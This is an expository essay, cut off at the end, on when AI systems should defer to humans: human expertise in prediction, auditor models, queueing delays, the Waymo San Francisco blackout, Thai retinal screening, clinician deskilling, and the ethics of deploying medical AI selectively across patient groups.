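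### When a person knows more than the model

A dermatologist can feel a mark on the skin and ask the patient when it appeared, but a model that uses only a photograph has neither kind of information. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) proposes a way to find the cases where a person adds information the model lacks. In the paper's opening thought experiment, two patients have identical X-rays, but only one has a collapsed lung. A model that uses only the X-ray must give both the same answer. If a physician can reliably tell such patients apart, the physician must know something that isn't in the X-ray.

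No two real X-rays are identical, so the method looks for groups of patients that the models can't usefully tell apart:

1. Choose the class of models that would be feasible for the task.
2. Divide the cases into groups within which no model in that class gives useful information about who has the disease.
3. In each group, use past cases to check whether the person's opinion is related to the true answer.
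4. If it is, use the opinion to adjust the prediction for that group. If it isn't, ignore it.

A group S qualifies in step 2 if every model f in the class satisfies

|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α for cases in S

Here X is the data the model receives, Y is the true answer, and α is a small tolerance. Cov is the covariance, which measures how much the model's output and the true answer rise and fall together. If α is zero, no model in the class produces output that has a linear relationship with the true answer inside the group, though the group may have a high or low rate of disease.

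Alur and colleagues prove that using the person's opinion in such a group gives a lower average squared error than any model in the class, if the covariance between the opinion and the truth is large enough to outweigh the tolerance α. The improvement is at least four times the square of that covariance, minus 2α.

They tried this on chest X-rays from 500 patients, using eight models from a public competition and three radiologists to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. Over all patients, the radiologists and the models did about equally well. But all eight models classified the same 148 patients (29.6%) as positive. The models couldn't distinguish between these patients, while the radiologists correctly recognised some of them as free of the condition.

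The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 had a collapse and 42 did not, which allows a closer comparison.

| | Collapses detected, of 106 | Patients correctly cleared, of 42 | Correct in total, of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight models | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

The radiologists made no fewer errors than the models. Alur and colleagues rated the radiologists higher because their correlation measure gives zero to any model that calls every patient positive. If a missed collapse is worse than a false alarm, passing these patients to a radiologist could do more harm than good.

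The radiologist's opinion is more useful as additional evidence. Before anyone reads the X-rays, a patient in this group has a 72% chance of a collapsed lung. The chance rises to 79% if radiologist 1 calls the X-ray positive and falls to 49% if radiologist 1 calls it negative. A hospital couldn't send the patients with negative readings home, but it could examine them again before treating them. The method is meant to use the radiologist's opinion this way, unlike ordinary deferral, in which the person's decision replaces the model's.

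*Distinguishing the Indistinguishable*, the first version of the paper, reports that the radiologists' opinion added something on the 148 patients for whom the models were unanimous. On the remaining patients, where the models' answers varied, the radiologists' performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of all but one of the models. A system that defers when an ensemble disagrees would therefore keep the 148 patients and send radiologists the ones on whom they had no clear advantage.

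The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so a physician who could also examine the patient might do better. But the correct answers in this test were the majority opinion of five other radiologists, so some of the radiologists' apparent advantage could come from tending to judge X-rays the same way as those five.

People can add information even when they are less accurate than a model overall. In a second test, participants looked at photographs of teams that had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each team had succeeded. The most accurate group of participants was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for an algorithm. Yet within every set of teams that the algorithm's class of models couldn't tell apart, people's guesses were related to whether the teams had succeeded.

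The method is hard to apply to a cluster with few cases, because a hospital needs past cases from a group, with both the person's opinion and the true answer, to find out whether the person adds anything there. The 148 patients were almost a third of the sample, and they were grouped by the models' agreement rather than by an unusual illness. The method also assumes that future patients come from the same distribution as past ones, which is not true of an unfamiliar case.

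### Auditor models

Another approach leaves every decision with the clinician and hides the predictions most likely to mislead. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) trained a second model, the auditor, to recognise cases where the first model is likely to be wrong or very uncertain. They tested three versions on emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville and a hospital in Boston. The two tasks were to predict at triage whether a patient would die or need intensive care, and at discharge whether the patient would return within 30 days.

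The researchers used two rules to simulate how a prediction would change the decisions clinicians had originally recorded, without any clinicians taking part. Under the first, the clinician always accepts a prediction for patients who are elderly, take many medicines, have at least five chronic conditions or arrive with a severe complaint, and accepts it 20% of the time for everyone else. Under the second, the clinician changes the decision only if the model predicts something worse than the clinician had expected. Both rules draw on earlier research into how clinicians respond to software alerts.

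The table gives the results as the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome gets a higher risk rating than one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The last column shows the best result among the three auditors in each row, which slightly overstates how well they did.

| | Clinicians alone | Model alone | All predictions shown | Some predictions hidden |
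|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Nashville | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Nashville | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

At triage, the model did better than the clinicians, and hiding some of its predictions lost part of the benefit. At discharge, the clinicians did better. Showing them every prediction lowered their performance to roughly the model's level, and hiding some predictions prevented most or all of that drop. With an artificial model that was right 95% of the time, showing all predictions for triage in Nashville gave 0.941, while hiding some gave at most 0.842. A hospital therefore has to know whether its clinicians or its model is better at a task before it can tell whether abstention will help.

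Brown and colleagues also checked whether hiding predictions would disadvantage some groups. With the realistic model, hiding some predictions often made error rates more equal across race, age and sex than showing them all did. They didn't examine smaller groups or rare conditions.

The simulation assumes that clinicians keep their original decision when the auditor hides a prediction, which is the assumption Jabbour and colleagues tested. It therefore can't show whether hiding predictions makes clinicians more reluctant to diagnose or treat. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model how people would interpret a missing prediction. Clinicians might learn that the software hides predictions when it is unreliable, and then put too much trust in the predictions it shows.

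The researchers note that the auditor may also be unprepared for patients unlike those the first model has seen, because it learns from that model's errors on its training data.

### Why rare cases can be hard for people

None of these experiments selected cases for being rare. They can show that people find many of a model's errors difficult, but models get ordinary cases wrong and unusual ones right often enough that the results may not apply to rare cases. There are reasons to expect people to have trouble with rare cases, and also reasons to expect them to cope better than a model.

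The most obvious problem is that people have little experience with unusual cases. Suppose 2% of melanomas have no pigment, and a dermatologist diagnoses 100 melanomas a year. The dermatologist would see about two without pigment each year, or forty in a twenty-year career. A model trained on 50,000 melanomas from many hospitals could have learned from 1,000 without pigment. If the trial included only a few of them, a similarity rule would still pass the patient from a model with 1,000 examples to a doctor with forty. The lack of trial evidence might justify the rule, but the doctor's experience is not a reason to expect a better decision.

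People also learn about cases they haven't seen themselves. A dermatologist may have read about melanomas without pigment, and knows that a mark that keeps growing is suspicious whatever its colour. They can also order a biopsy, or ask a colleague who has seen more of these melanomas. But people have less of an advantage with a disease that is rare everywhere than with a case like Schuster's dog in the snow, unless they can get information that the model didn't have.

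Doctors may also get too little feedback to improve. According to Wolczynski and colleagues, physicians often don't learn how their diagnoses turned out. The dermatologist may hear about needless biopsies but not about missed cancers. A biopsy shows within days whether the mark was cancer, but if the dermatologist tells the patient not to worry, a missed melanoma may be found a year later at a different hospital. With only two such patients a year, one unreported mistake removes half of that year's evidence.

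It may also be unclear what the right answer was. For conditions without a decisive test, researchers often rely on a panel of experts, as both Jabbour and colleagues and Alur and colleagues did. A panel makes the answer more reliable if each member is usually right. Suppose five experts judge a case independently and the majority decides. If each has an 85% chance of being right, the majority is right 97% of the time. If the condition is so unfamiliar that each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right 32% of the time, less often than a single expert would be. Real experts also share training and textbooks, so they tend to make the same mistakes. In such unfamiliar cases, a hospital that judged its doctors against the panel could record a correct diagnosis as an error.

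## Delay, workload and loss of skill among those who take over

The experiments with clinicians and volunteers measured how often people were right once they had a case to judge. In a working service, the case first has to wait until somebody is free. A dermatologist may recognise a pigmentless melanoma at once, but that helps the patient less if the photograph has been in a queue for three months.

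### How waiting times grow

Suppose one reviewer needs six minutes per case on average and so can clear 10 an hour. The system passes on λ cases an hour at random moments, and the reviewer takes them in order. Let W be the average time in hours from a case's arrival to its decision, and L the average number of cases waiting or under review. In the standard model of such a queue, where review times vary widely around their average, a new case has to wait for the L cases ahead of it and then for its own review:

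W = (L + 1) / 10

The number of cases present also equals the arrival rate times the average stay, L = λ × W. Substituting this into the first equation gives

W = 1 / (10 − λ)

| Cases passed on per hour | Average number with the reviewer | Average time to a decision | Share that take over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 12 minutes | 1% |
| 8 | 4 | 30 minutes | 14% |
| 9 | 9 | 1 hour | 37% |
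| 9.5 | 19 | 2 hours | 61% |

At 10 cases an hour or more, the average never settles, and the queue keeps growing for as long as that rate lasts.

When referrals rise from 8 to 9.5 an hour, the people whose cases are passed on wait four times as long. The change can look trivial to a developer because, if the system receives 100 cases an hour, its coverage falls only from 92% to 90.5% and its selective risk probably improves a little.

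A long enough delay can cancel the advantage of a more accurate decision. In the invented clinic, clinicians erred on 15% of the sparse cluster and the model on 25%. If a decision is useless after an hour and 8 cases arrive per hour, clinicians decide 86% of cases in time and get 85% of those right, so 73.5% of patients get a correct decision in time. An immediate prediction from the model would give 75%. With 9.5 cases per hour, the clinicians' figure falls to 33%, although their error rate is still 15%.

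Few medical decisions have such a strict deadline. A two-hour delay makes no difference when assessing a mark on the skin, but it can matter a great deal in sepsis. A reviewer can also take urgent cases first, which protects those patients but makes the others wait longer. This only works if somebody can tell which cases are urgent before reviewing them, and that may be hard when the cases are unfamiliar.

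### Why abstentions come in bursts

The formula assumes that cases arrive independently. Suppose 1,000 machines each have a 1% chance of needing help in a given hour, for unrelated reasons. About ten will need it in a typical hour, and the number will exceed twenty less than once every 500 hours. But a single outside change can make the inputs of hundreds of machines unusual at once. After a hospital replaces its scanner, its software may reject every new image. If the laboratory's computers fail, a system like COMPOSER, which is sensitive to missing data, may mark patients on every ward as indeterminate.

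Recovery from a burst of cases is slow. Suppose a reviewer who can clear 10 cases an hour normally gets 8, and has 4 on hand when 30 arrive in one hour. At the end of that hour, 24 cases are left, and a new one takes about two and a half hours to be decided. When arrivals return to 8 an hour, the backlog shrinks by only 2 cases an hour, so it takes another ten hours to get back to 4. Arrivals still average about 9 an hour over the day, which is below the reviewer's capacity, so a manager who staffed for the daily average would not have expected the delay.

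Organisations often deal with uneven demand by pooling staff. If two reviewers who each get 9.5 cases an hour share a single queue, the average time to a decision falls from two hours to about one, because one of them is often free when the other is busy. Pooling helps much less when the same event increases everyone's caseload.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had about 1,000 cars in the city (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

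Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it first asks a remote employee to confirm that the car can go, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after a power cut, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the cut. But requests for confirmation spiked, and the backlog delayed replies and added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

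In a filing to the state's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that some signals were dark by noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. Requests began to rise well above their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Some of these had other causes, such as heavy traffic. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car by hand. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, puts the number of retrievals at 63 or more.

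If staff approved most of the requests, the checks took a lot of time and changed few decisions. Waymo did not report in either account how often an employee told a car to stay where it was, so readers cannot weigh the delays against any collisions the checks prevented.

The stalled taxis held up emergency crews and public transit, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and firefighters at the substation had to move a third out of the way. Cars blocked public transit vehicles in seven incidents, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. The agency counted 42 reported incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday.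 It thinks the true number was higher because staff were too busy to record everything, but it warns that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. This fits the pattern of a burst, in which a backlog remains after its cause has ended, although the cars also had to leave streets that were still jammed.

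The city's emergency dispatchers also faced delays when they phoned Waymo. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., they called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and SFMTA reports that one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The power cut increased the cars' need for help while leaving dispatchers less time to give it, because they were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

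Waymo said at a city hearing in March 2026 that about 70 employees are on duty at any time to assist its entire fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. If all 829 cars had asked for help at the same moment and each answer took one minute, the last car would have waited about 12 minutes, even with all 70 employees helping only those cars. The requests were actually spread over hours, but a car waiting in a junction also blocks the cars behind it, and some of those may then need help too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures from that night. He speculated that sorting and assigning requests poorly could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone.

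Accounts of the cause differ. CBS News reported that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed. In its filing, Waymo doesn't mention this and blames the volume of requests. The volume is the better-supported explanation, since the company told the hearing that the surge had also slowed its hotline answers. Some cars may also have lost their connection.

### What changed after the power cut

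Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and leads to fewer requests. At the hearing, Waymo apologised and, according to SFCTA, described more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. The company declined to disclose the ratio of remote staff to cars or how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

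Telling the cars about a blackout lets them handle more dark junctions without a person. This shortens the queue for human checks, and it is safe if the software was already right about nearly all of these junctions. But the company had introduced the checks as a precaution, and it hasn't given error rates for dark junctions with and without them.

Critics mostly blamed the organisation around the cars. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist, called the stalls an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to control how companies use remote assistance. The head of the city's emergency department objected that police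 and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance", according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. The engineering professor Billy Riggs took nearly the opposite view, telling CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a connection and that less human involvement would make them safer.

Riggs and the other critics could all be right. Smith's main point is that what a car does while it waits matters. A car parked at the kerb can wait ten minutes for an answer without harming anyone, so fewer staff are enough, but a car in the middle of a junction needs an answer in seconds.

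Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for its current rulemaking. San Francisco asked for mandatory emergency plans that companies would test with the city, with requirements that grow with fleet size. In April 2026, the California DMV adopted new rules (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and, when local officials close off an emergency zone, direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The DMV also set standards for the qualifications and training of remote staff, but its announcement includes no minimum number of staff and no limit on how long a car may wait for one of them. Another state law will penalise companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to *California will fine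 robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026).

Waymo can also withdraw the whole service before a burst begins. In November 2026, after several of its cars stalled in heavy rain, it stopped operating in the San Francisco Bay Area before the next storms (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026). Most taxi passengers can travel another way or stay at home, but an emergency department that switched off its software in a crisis would still have all its patients to treat.

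The harm in San Francisco fell on whoever was in the ambulance, on the bus or behind the stalled car, rather than on a group that was underrepresented in Waymo's data. Checking the data's coverage by sex, age or ethnicity would not have revealed it, nor would measuring the error rate of the cars' decisions at junctions.

### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

In an earlier case from medicine, the rule for abstaining itself caused a delay. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examines the use of Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses there used to send photographs of patients' eyes to a specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. The software was supposed to give a result within minutes.

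The developers had set the software to reject poor-quality photographs to avoid errors. In the first six months, it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Many clinics couldn't make the room dark enough for a good photograph, so the software was rejecting photographs of ordinary patients taken in ordinary conditions.

Under the study's rules, patients whose images the software rejected had to see an eye specialist at another site on another day. This was a burden for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when the software rejected a photograph in which they could see no sign of disease, and they spent time trying to take a better one. Some discouraged patients from joining the study because they feared it would cause them needless hardship.

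The researchers then changed the procedure so that specialists would review the rejected images together with the patients' medical records and refer only those patients who seemed to need it. The software still rejected the same images, but patients no longer had to travel just because a photograph was dark. This gave specialists more work, although a shortage of specialists had been a reason for introducing the software.

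These numbers describe software from 2018 and 2019, count images rather than patients, and don't show how often a rejection delayed treatment for someone who had the disease. They still show that the burden of an abstention can be far greater than the reviewer's time. A developer who set the penalty for abstaining, d in Chow's rule, based only on the few minutes a specialist spends on a case would have left out the patient's lost day of work.

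### Whether people lose skill

A system that takes over the routine cases also changes the work of the people who handle the rest. In the invented clinic, clinicians used to decide 10,000 cases and now decide only the 1,000 in the cluster. If the clinic keeps all its clinicians, each gets a tenth as much practice as before. If it keeps a tenth of them, each sees as many cases as before, but only from the cluster. Clinicians no longer see common cases to compare these with, and trainees have no easy ones to start on.

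The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. Doctors then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

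| | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before, without the software | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without the software | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with the software | 734 | 25.3% |

The share of unassisted examinations that found an adenoma fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. One explanation is that doctors had come to rely on the software's highlighting and searched less carefully when it was off.

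However, nobody randomised patients between the two periods, so something else may have changed. Critics noted that the centres did far more examinations in the second period, 1,382 compared with 795, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer growths. The last row of the table partly supports this objection. Even with the software's help, doctors found adenomas less often than they had before without it, although the small difference could be chance. If the only change had been a loss of unaided skill, the software should have made up for at least part of it, though it is hard to say how much. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose an ability built up over thousands of examinations. A change in attention seems more likely than lost knowledge, and it might reverse quickly.

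The software in Poland assisted doctors and did not abstain, so the study is only indirect evidence about deferral. The most similar deferral system would be one that advises on most cases and gives no advice on a few. Doctors used to the advice must then decide without it, on cases that are probably harder than usual. When a system decides the routine cases alone, doctors have no advice to rely on, but they lose all practice on those cases. Their loss of skill could be greater than with an advisory system and take longer to appear.

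### Whether automation frees time for hard cases

Defenders of automation reply that experts waste much of their time on easy cases and could spend it on difficult ones. At six minutes each, the invented clinic's 10,000 cases take 1,000 hours. If the model decides 9,000 of them and the clinic keeps its staff, clinicians can spend an hour on each case in the cluster, which could give them time to examine the patient, order a test and ask a colleague.

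The best evidence that software can save this kind of time comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 80,000 women to this procedure or to one in which software first scored the risk of cancer. Two radiologists then read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the others. Radiologists using the software did 44% fewer readings and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under the normal procedure.

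The trial shows that a service can cut routine work without finding fewer cancers, at least when a person still looks at every image. It doesn't show that radiologists spent the saved hours on difficult patients. The software also assigned a second reader to women with high risk scores, and an unusual cancer can get a low score. A woman whose cancer was unlike any in the training data might therefore have had one reader instead of the usual two.

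Deferral could even give people more experience of rare cases if it sent similar cases to the same person. The dermatologist in the earlier example saw about two pigmentless melanomas a year. If software recognised such marks at 50 practices and sent them all to one specialist, that specialist would see about 100 a year and could become much better at diagnosing them. But the software would have to recognise the marks as unusual, which detectors often fail to do, and the specialist would need enough time to keep the queue short.

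A hospital may prefer to use the savings to cut costs. If the invented clinic cuts its staff in proportion to the cases that remain, clinicians again have six minutes per case, but every case is now hard and may need twelve. A reviewer who cleared 10 cases an hour would then clear only 5. If cases kept arriving at 8 an hour, which used to mean a 30-minute wait, the queue would grow without limit.

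## Whether it is fair to predict for some people and not for others

If the invented clinic uses the model's savings to cut staff, the patients in the cluster end up worse off. If their care instead stays the same while everyone else's improves, some people would still call this unfair, because only the patients who were already well represented in the data benefit.

Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, defend the arrangement. They consider a model that works well for most patients but badly, or unpredictably, for a group with little training data. Its developers have three options:

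- **Delayed deployment:** nobody gets the model until it works well for every group.
- **Expedited deployment:** everyone gets it now, because it works well for most people.
- **Selective deployment:** developers release it for the groups on which it works well and withhold it from the others.

Delaying a model's deployment denies well-represented patients a benefit they could have now, while deploying it for everyone now exposes the others to unreliable predictions. Selective deployment avoids both harms by using the model only for the well-represented patients. Vandersluis and Savulescu argue that this leaves the excluded patients no worse off than before.

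### A breast cancer model for women

Their simpler example is a model that predicts how a patient with breast cancer would do under different treatments. Researchers at the University of Cambridge built it from the records of almost a million women. About 300,000 Americans a year get the disease, roughly 3,000 of them men. Male patients are 35% more likely to die of it than female patients, partly because they are diagnosed later. They also differ from women in their hormones and in how the disease presents, so predictions based on women's data may be wrong for them.

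Vandersluis and Savulescu think the researchers were right to release the model for women only, because many women needed help urgently and men lost nothing by it. If the researchers had added the few male records available and released the model for everyone, it might have recommended the wrong treatment for men and become less accurate for women too. Waiting until it worked for men would have denied women the benefit without helping men in the meantime.

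Philosophers call this last outcome levelling down, where a policy makes people more equal by making some worse off and nobody better off. Most people find it hard to accept when it means that some patients lose a cancer treatment.

Men are no worse off than they were before the model, but they fall further behind women.

### DermAssist and historic injustice

The harder example is a skin model from Google. Scientists at the company reported in 2020 that it diagnosed skin conditions about as well as dermatologists and better than general practitioners or nurses. Google (2021) then announced plans to pilot a web-based tool, later known as DermAssist. Users photograph a skin problem from three angles and answer questions, including one about their skin type. According to Vandersluis and Savulescu, Google released the tool in Europe to people of all skin tones.

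Dermatologists often classify skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, from type I (palest) to type VI (darkest). Only 46 of the 16,530 training samples and 1 of the 4,146 validation samples came from people with type VI skin. The model covered 26 conditions, so it had fewer than two type VI training samples per condition on average, and at least 25 conditions had no type VI validation samples. Even if the model was right on the single validation sample, the calculation used earlier for error-free clusters gives an upper bound of 95% on its error rate for type VI skin, at 95% confidence.

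Google said it had since added data, including millions of curated images, according to Vice's *Google's New Dermatology App Wasn't Designed for People With Darker Skin*. It also shared slides in which the model was 87.9% accurate for Black patients, better than for any other ethnicity. But the study behind the slides had few patients with type V skin and none with type VI, the darkest, so the reassuring figure for Black patients left out the people with the least data.

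Vandersluis and Savulescu ask what Google should have done if DermAssist helped light-skinned people with melanoma and harmed dark-skinned ones. They don't claim to know whether it harmed anyone, because Google has published no results from its use in practice. Melanoma looks somewhat different in dark-skinned people and is much rarer, with about one patient for every thirty with light skin. So far, the case resembles that of men with breast cancer.

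The difference is that dark-skinned patients have suffered historic injustice in medicine. Some of their data may be missing because they have worse access to care or distrust medicine after abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiments. They already have worse outcomes from melanoma, so they may need a good model more.

One could compare offering a skin model only to light-skinned people with running an emergency room that turns everyone else away. Vandersluis and Savulescu reply that a hospital can open its emergency room to everyone by changing its policy, but no policy can create an accurate model when the data don't exist. They admit that the distinction isn't sharp. The data may be missing because nobody tried hard enough to reach the patients, and a company worth $1.5 trillion could presumably pay for that effort. Their argument assumes that money alone couldn't solve the problem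 quickly.

On that assumption, they argue that the answer depends on whether the tool does dark-skinned people more good than harm. Google seems to have accepted many false alarms so that the tool would miss few cancers. If these alarms lead more dark-skinned people to see a specialist and get effective treatment, the tool may help them overall despite the needless worry. In that case, Google should offer it to everyone, with accuracy figures for each group. If the tool harms dark-skinned people overall, there is a strong argument for offering it only to light-skinned people while Google urgently collects more data.

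The conclusion comes with conditions. Developers should tell the excluded patients why they are excluded and when that will change. Health services should make it easier and cheaper for these patients to see a professional, and give professionals better training in diagnosing them. Regulators should keep the delay in including these patients short, and public money should be used where necessary.

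### How much priority the worse off should have

Vandersluis and Savulescu reject the objection that people who are already worse off should never have to wait while others benefit. They answer that this rule would also keep the breast cancer model from women. Limiting the rule to victims of historic injustice would not change this, they argue, because those the model excludes include men of African descent.

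The second reply is weaker than the first. These men get no predictions because they are men, and the data on men are sparse mostly because the disease is rare in men. A critic can limit the objection to cases where injustice helped create the gap in the data, which would include melanoma but not male breast cancer. Vandersluis and Savulescu nearly concede this when they say there may be fewer legitimate reasons for the missing data on dark skin.

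To decide how much the disadvantage should count, they turn to the philosopher Derek Parfit's priority view. As they describe it, a benefit matters more if it goes to someone worse off, but a large enough benefit to better-off people can still outweigh it. A simplified version uses a weight w that is greater than 1 but not infinite:

value = benefit to the better off + w × benefit to the worse off

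If the excluded patients' care stays the same, the second term is zero whether or not the model is delayed, so no value of w makes delay the better choice. The weight w matters only if selective deployment makes the excluded patients worse off, or if delay would get them a working model sooner.

In the version of the invented clinic where clinicians slip, having the model leads to 450 fewer errors on common cases and 50 more on the cluster. The model is worth having unless an error in the cluster counts more than nine times as much as an error on a common case. The priority view doesn't determine whether a weight of nine is too high.

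Someone who objects to inequality itself can still prefer delay, because it keeps the gap from growing, but they have to accept levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) rejects levelling down and argues that developers should level up instead, by improving the model for the groups it serves worst. That would be better for everyone, but the paper acknowledges that it can be slow and expensive and isn't always possible. Until the model improves for those groups, developers still have to choose between delay and selective deployment.

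### Whether the exclusion is temporary

Selective deployment could also remove the incentive to improve the model for small groups. Suppose a company can earn $100 million from a skin model for lighter skin. Extending it to darker skin would cost $5 million and bring in another $3 million. If regulators approve only a model that works for everyone, the company will spend the $5 million to earn the $100 million. If they allow selective deployment, the company can earn the $100 million without the extension and would lose $2 million by adding it, so it may never build it.

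In this example, requiring the company to wait isn't levelling down, because dark-skinned patients get a model they would not otherwise have had. But the same requirement could leave everyone without a model if nobody can collect the missing data at a reasonable price.

Vandersluis and Savulescu recognise the problem with incentives. They want regulators to check that there is a good scientific reason for releasing the model in stages, and that the developer has a suitable plan for the remaining groups and carries it out in time. This could keep pressure on the developer without delaying the model for everyone else, but only if the regulator would withdraw approval from a popular product when the developer missed its deadline.

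Their conditions are also in tension. They think selective deployment is easier to justify when developers can't collect data on the excluded group soon, as with rare diseases, yet those groups are the least likely to be included later. They accept that some very small groups may never get a model, and say the priority for those groups is to prevent unsafe predictions. The defence of excluding these patients therefore depends on their getting good care from people indefinitely, since their exclusion may be permanent.

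### Whether the excluded are no worse off

In *Selective Deployment of AI in Healthcare*, Marie Kerguelen Feldblyum Le Blevennec (2025) argues that selective deployment could lead to a long-term decline in human expertise. Small groups, such as people with rare diseases, would still depend on that expertise after the model was in use for everyone else. She argues that ethical deployment requires preserving it.

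Doctors often learn to treat a rare group partly by treating a common one. Suppose an oncologist sees 200 women and two men with breast cancer each year and estimates each patient's prognosis. If the model takes over the estimates for women, the oncologist makes two estimates a year without help instead of 202. Men's disease differs from women's, but much of the oncologist's judgement about tumour size or spread may come from treating women.

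It is uncertain how large this effect would be. The Polish colonoscopy study is only indirect evidence that doctors lose skill, and an oncologist who uses a prognostic model still examines and treats the women.

Vandersluis and Savulescu's proposal to train professionals better would help, but training may not replace regular practice. A health service could also concentrate the excluded patients in a few specialist centres, or have doctors decide some ordinary cases without the model. Both measures cost money or cause inconvenience, and well-represented patients would bear part of that burden.

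If expertise does decline, selective deployment faces the same objection that Vandersluis and Savulescu raise against expedited deployment. They reject releasing a harmful model to everyone because that would treat harm to dark-skinned patients as "collateral damage" in helping light-skinned ones. Worse care from doctors who have lost practice would also harm one group as a result of helping another. This harm would be slower and harder to trace, but no more acceptable.

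### Whether the others really benefit

The charge of levelling down also depends on the model helping the people it is used for. Gallifant, Bitterman and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical debates amidst flawed healthcare artificial intelligence metrics*, question how often developers can know before release that it will. They compare selective deployment with "equitable deployment", in which a model is held back until it performs equally well across groups. They don't take a side, but several of their points favour waiting.

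A model usually performs best during development, so results from that stage may overstate how much it benefits the majority. If it fails for some groups even at that stage, it may be relying on superficial clues in the data, and could become less accurate for everyone in ordinary use. In that case, the majority loses less from a delay than the levelling-down argument assumes.

This applies less to the Cambridge model, which excludes men because its training data included none and the disease differs between the sexes, not because of hidden clues. Gallifant and colleagues agree that such biological differences can justify separate models. They are more suspicious when accuracy depends on something that shouldn't affect the diagnosis, as is often true of race. Goetz and colleagues warn that excluding people by social category can perpetuate past injustice even when developers intend it as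 a safety measure.

Recent evidence on consumer skin apps supports the doubts about benefit. International Business Times' *AI Skin Cancer Apps Fail Accuracy Test* reports a December 2026 study of ten apps whose makers claim they can assess skin marks from photographs. The targets for each app were to flag at least 90% of the 83 precancerous or cancerous marks and clear at least 80% of the 110 benign ones. No app met both. Two met the first only by flagging nearly every photograph, and another missed all 20 melanomas.

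The sample had few people with darker skin, so these failures mostly concern the patients whom selective deployment is supposed to help. The study didn't name the apps, and they may be much worse than the software hospitals use. Still, a developer who wants to exclude one group should first have to show that the model helps the others. Vandersluis and Savulescu themselves call DermAssist's benefit to light-skinned patients "postulated, but not proven".

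Gallifant and colleagues recommend a period of silent evaluation, during which the model runs on real patients but doesn't affect their care. This delays the benefit for everyone, but the hospital learns which groups the model would help and which it would harm.

### When a less accurate model is still an improvement

A model can work less well for one group than for another and still be better than the care the first group already gets. *The Permissibility of Biased AI in a Biased World* (Muyskens, Ballantyne, Savulescu and colleagues, 2024) discusses software from Singapore that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease.

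| | Patients needing referral whom it detects | Other patients whom it correctly clears |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese patients | 100% | 76% |
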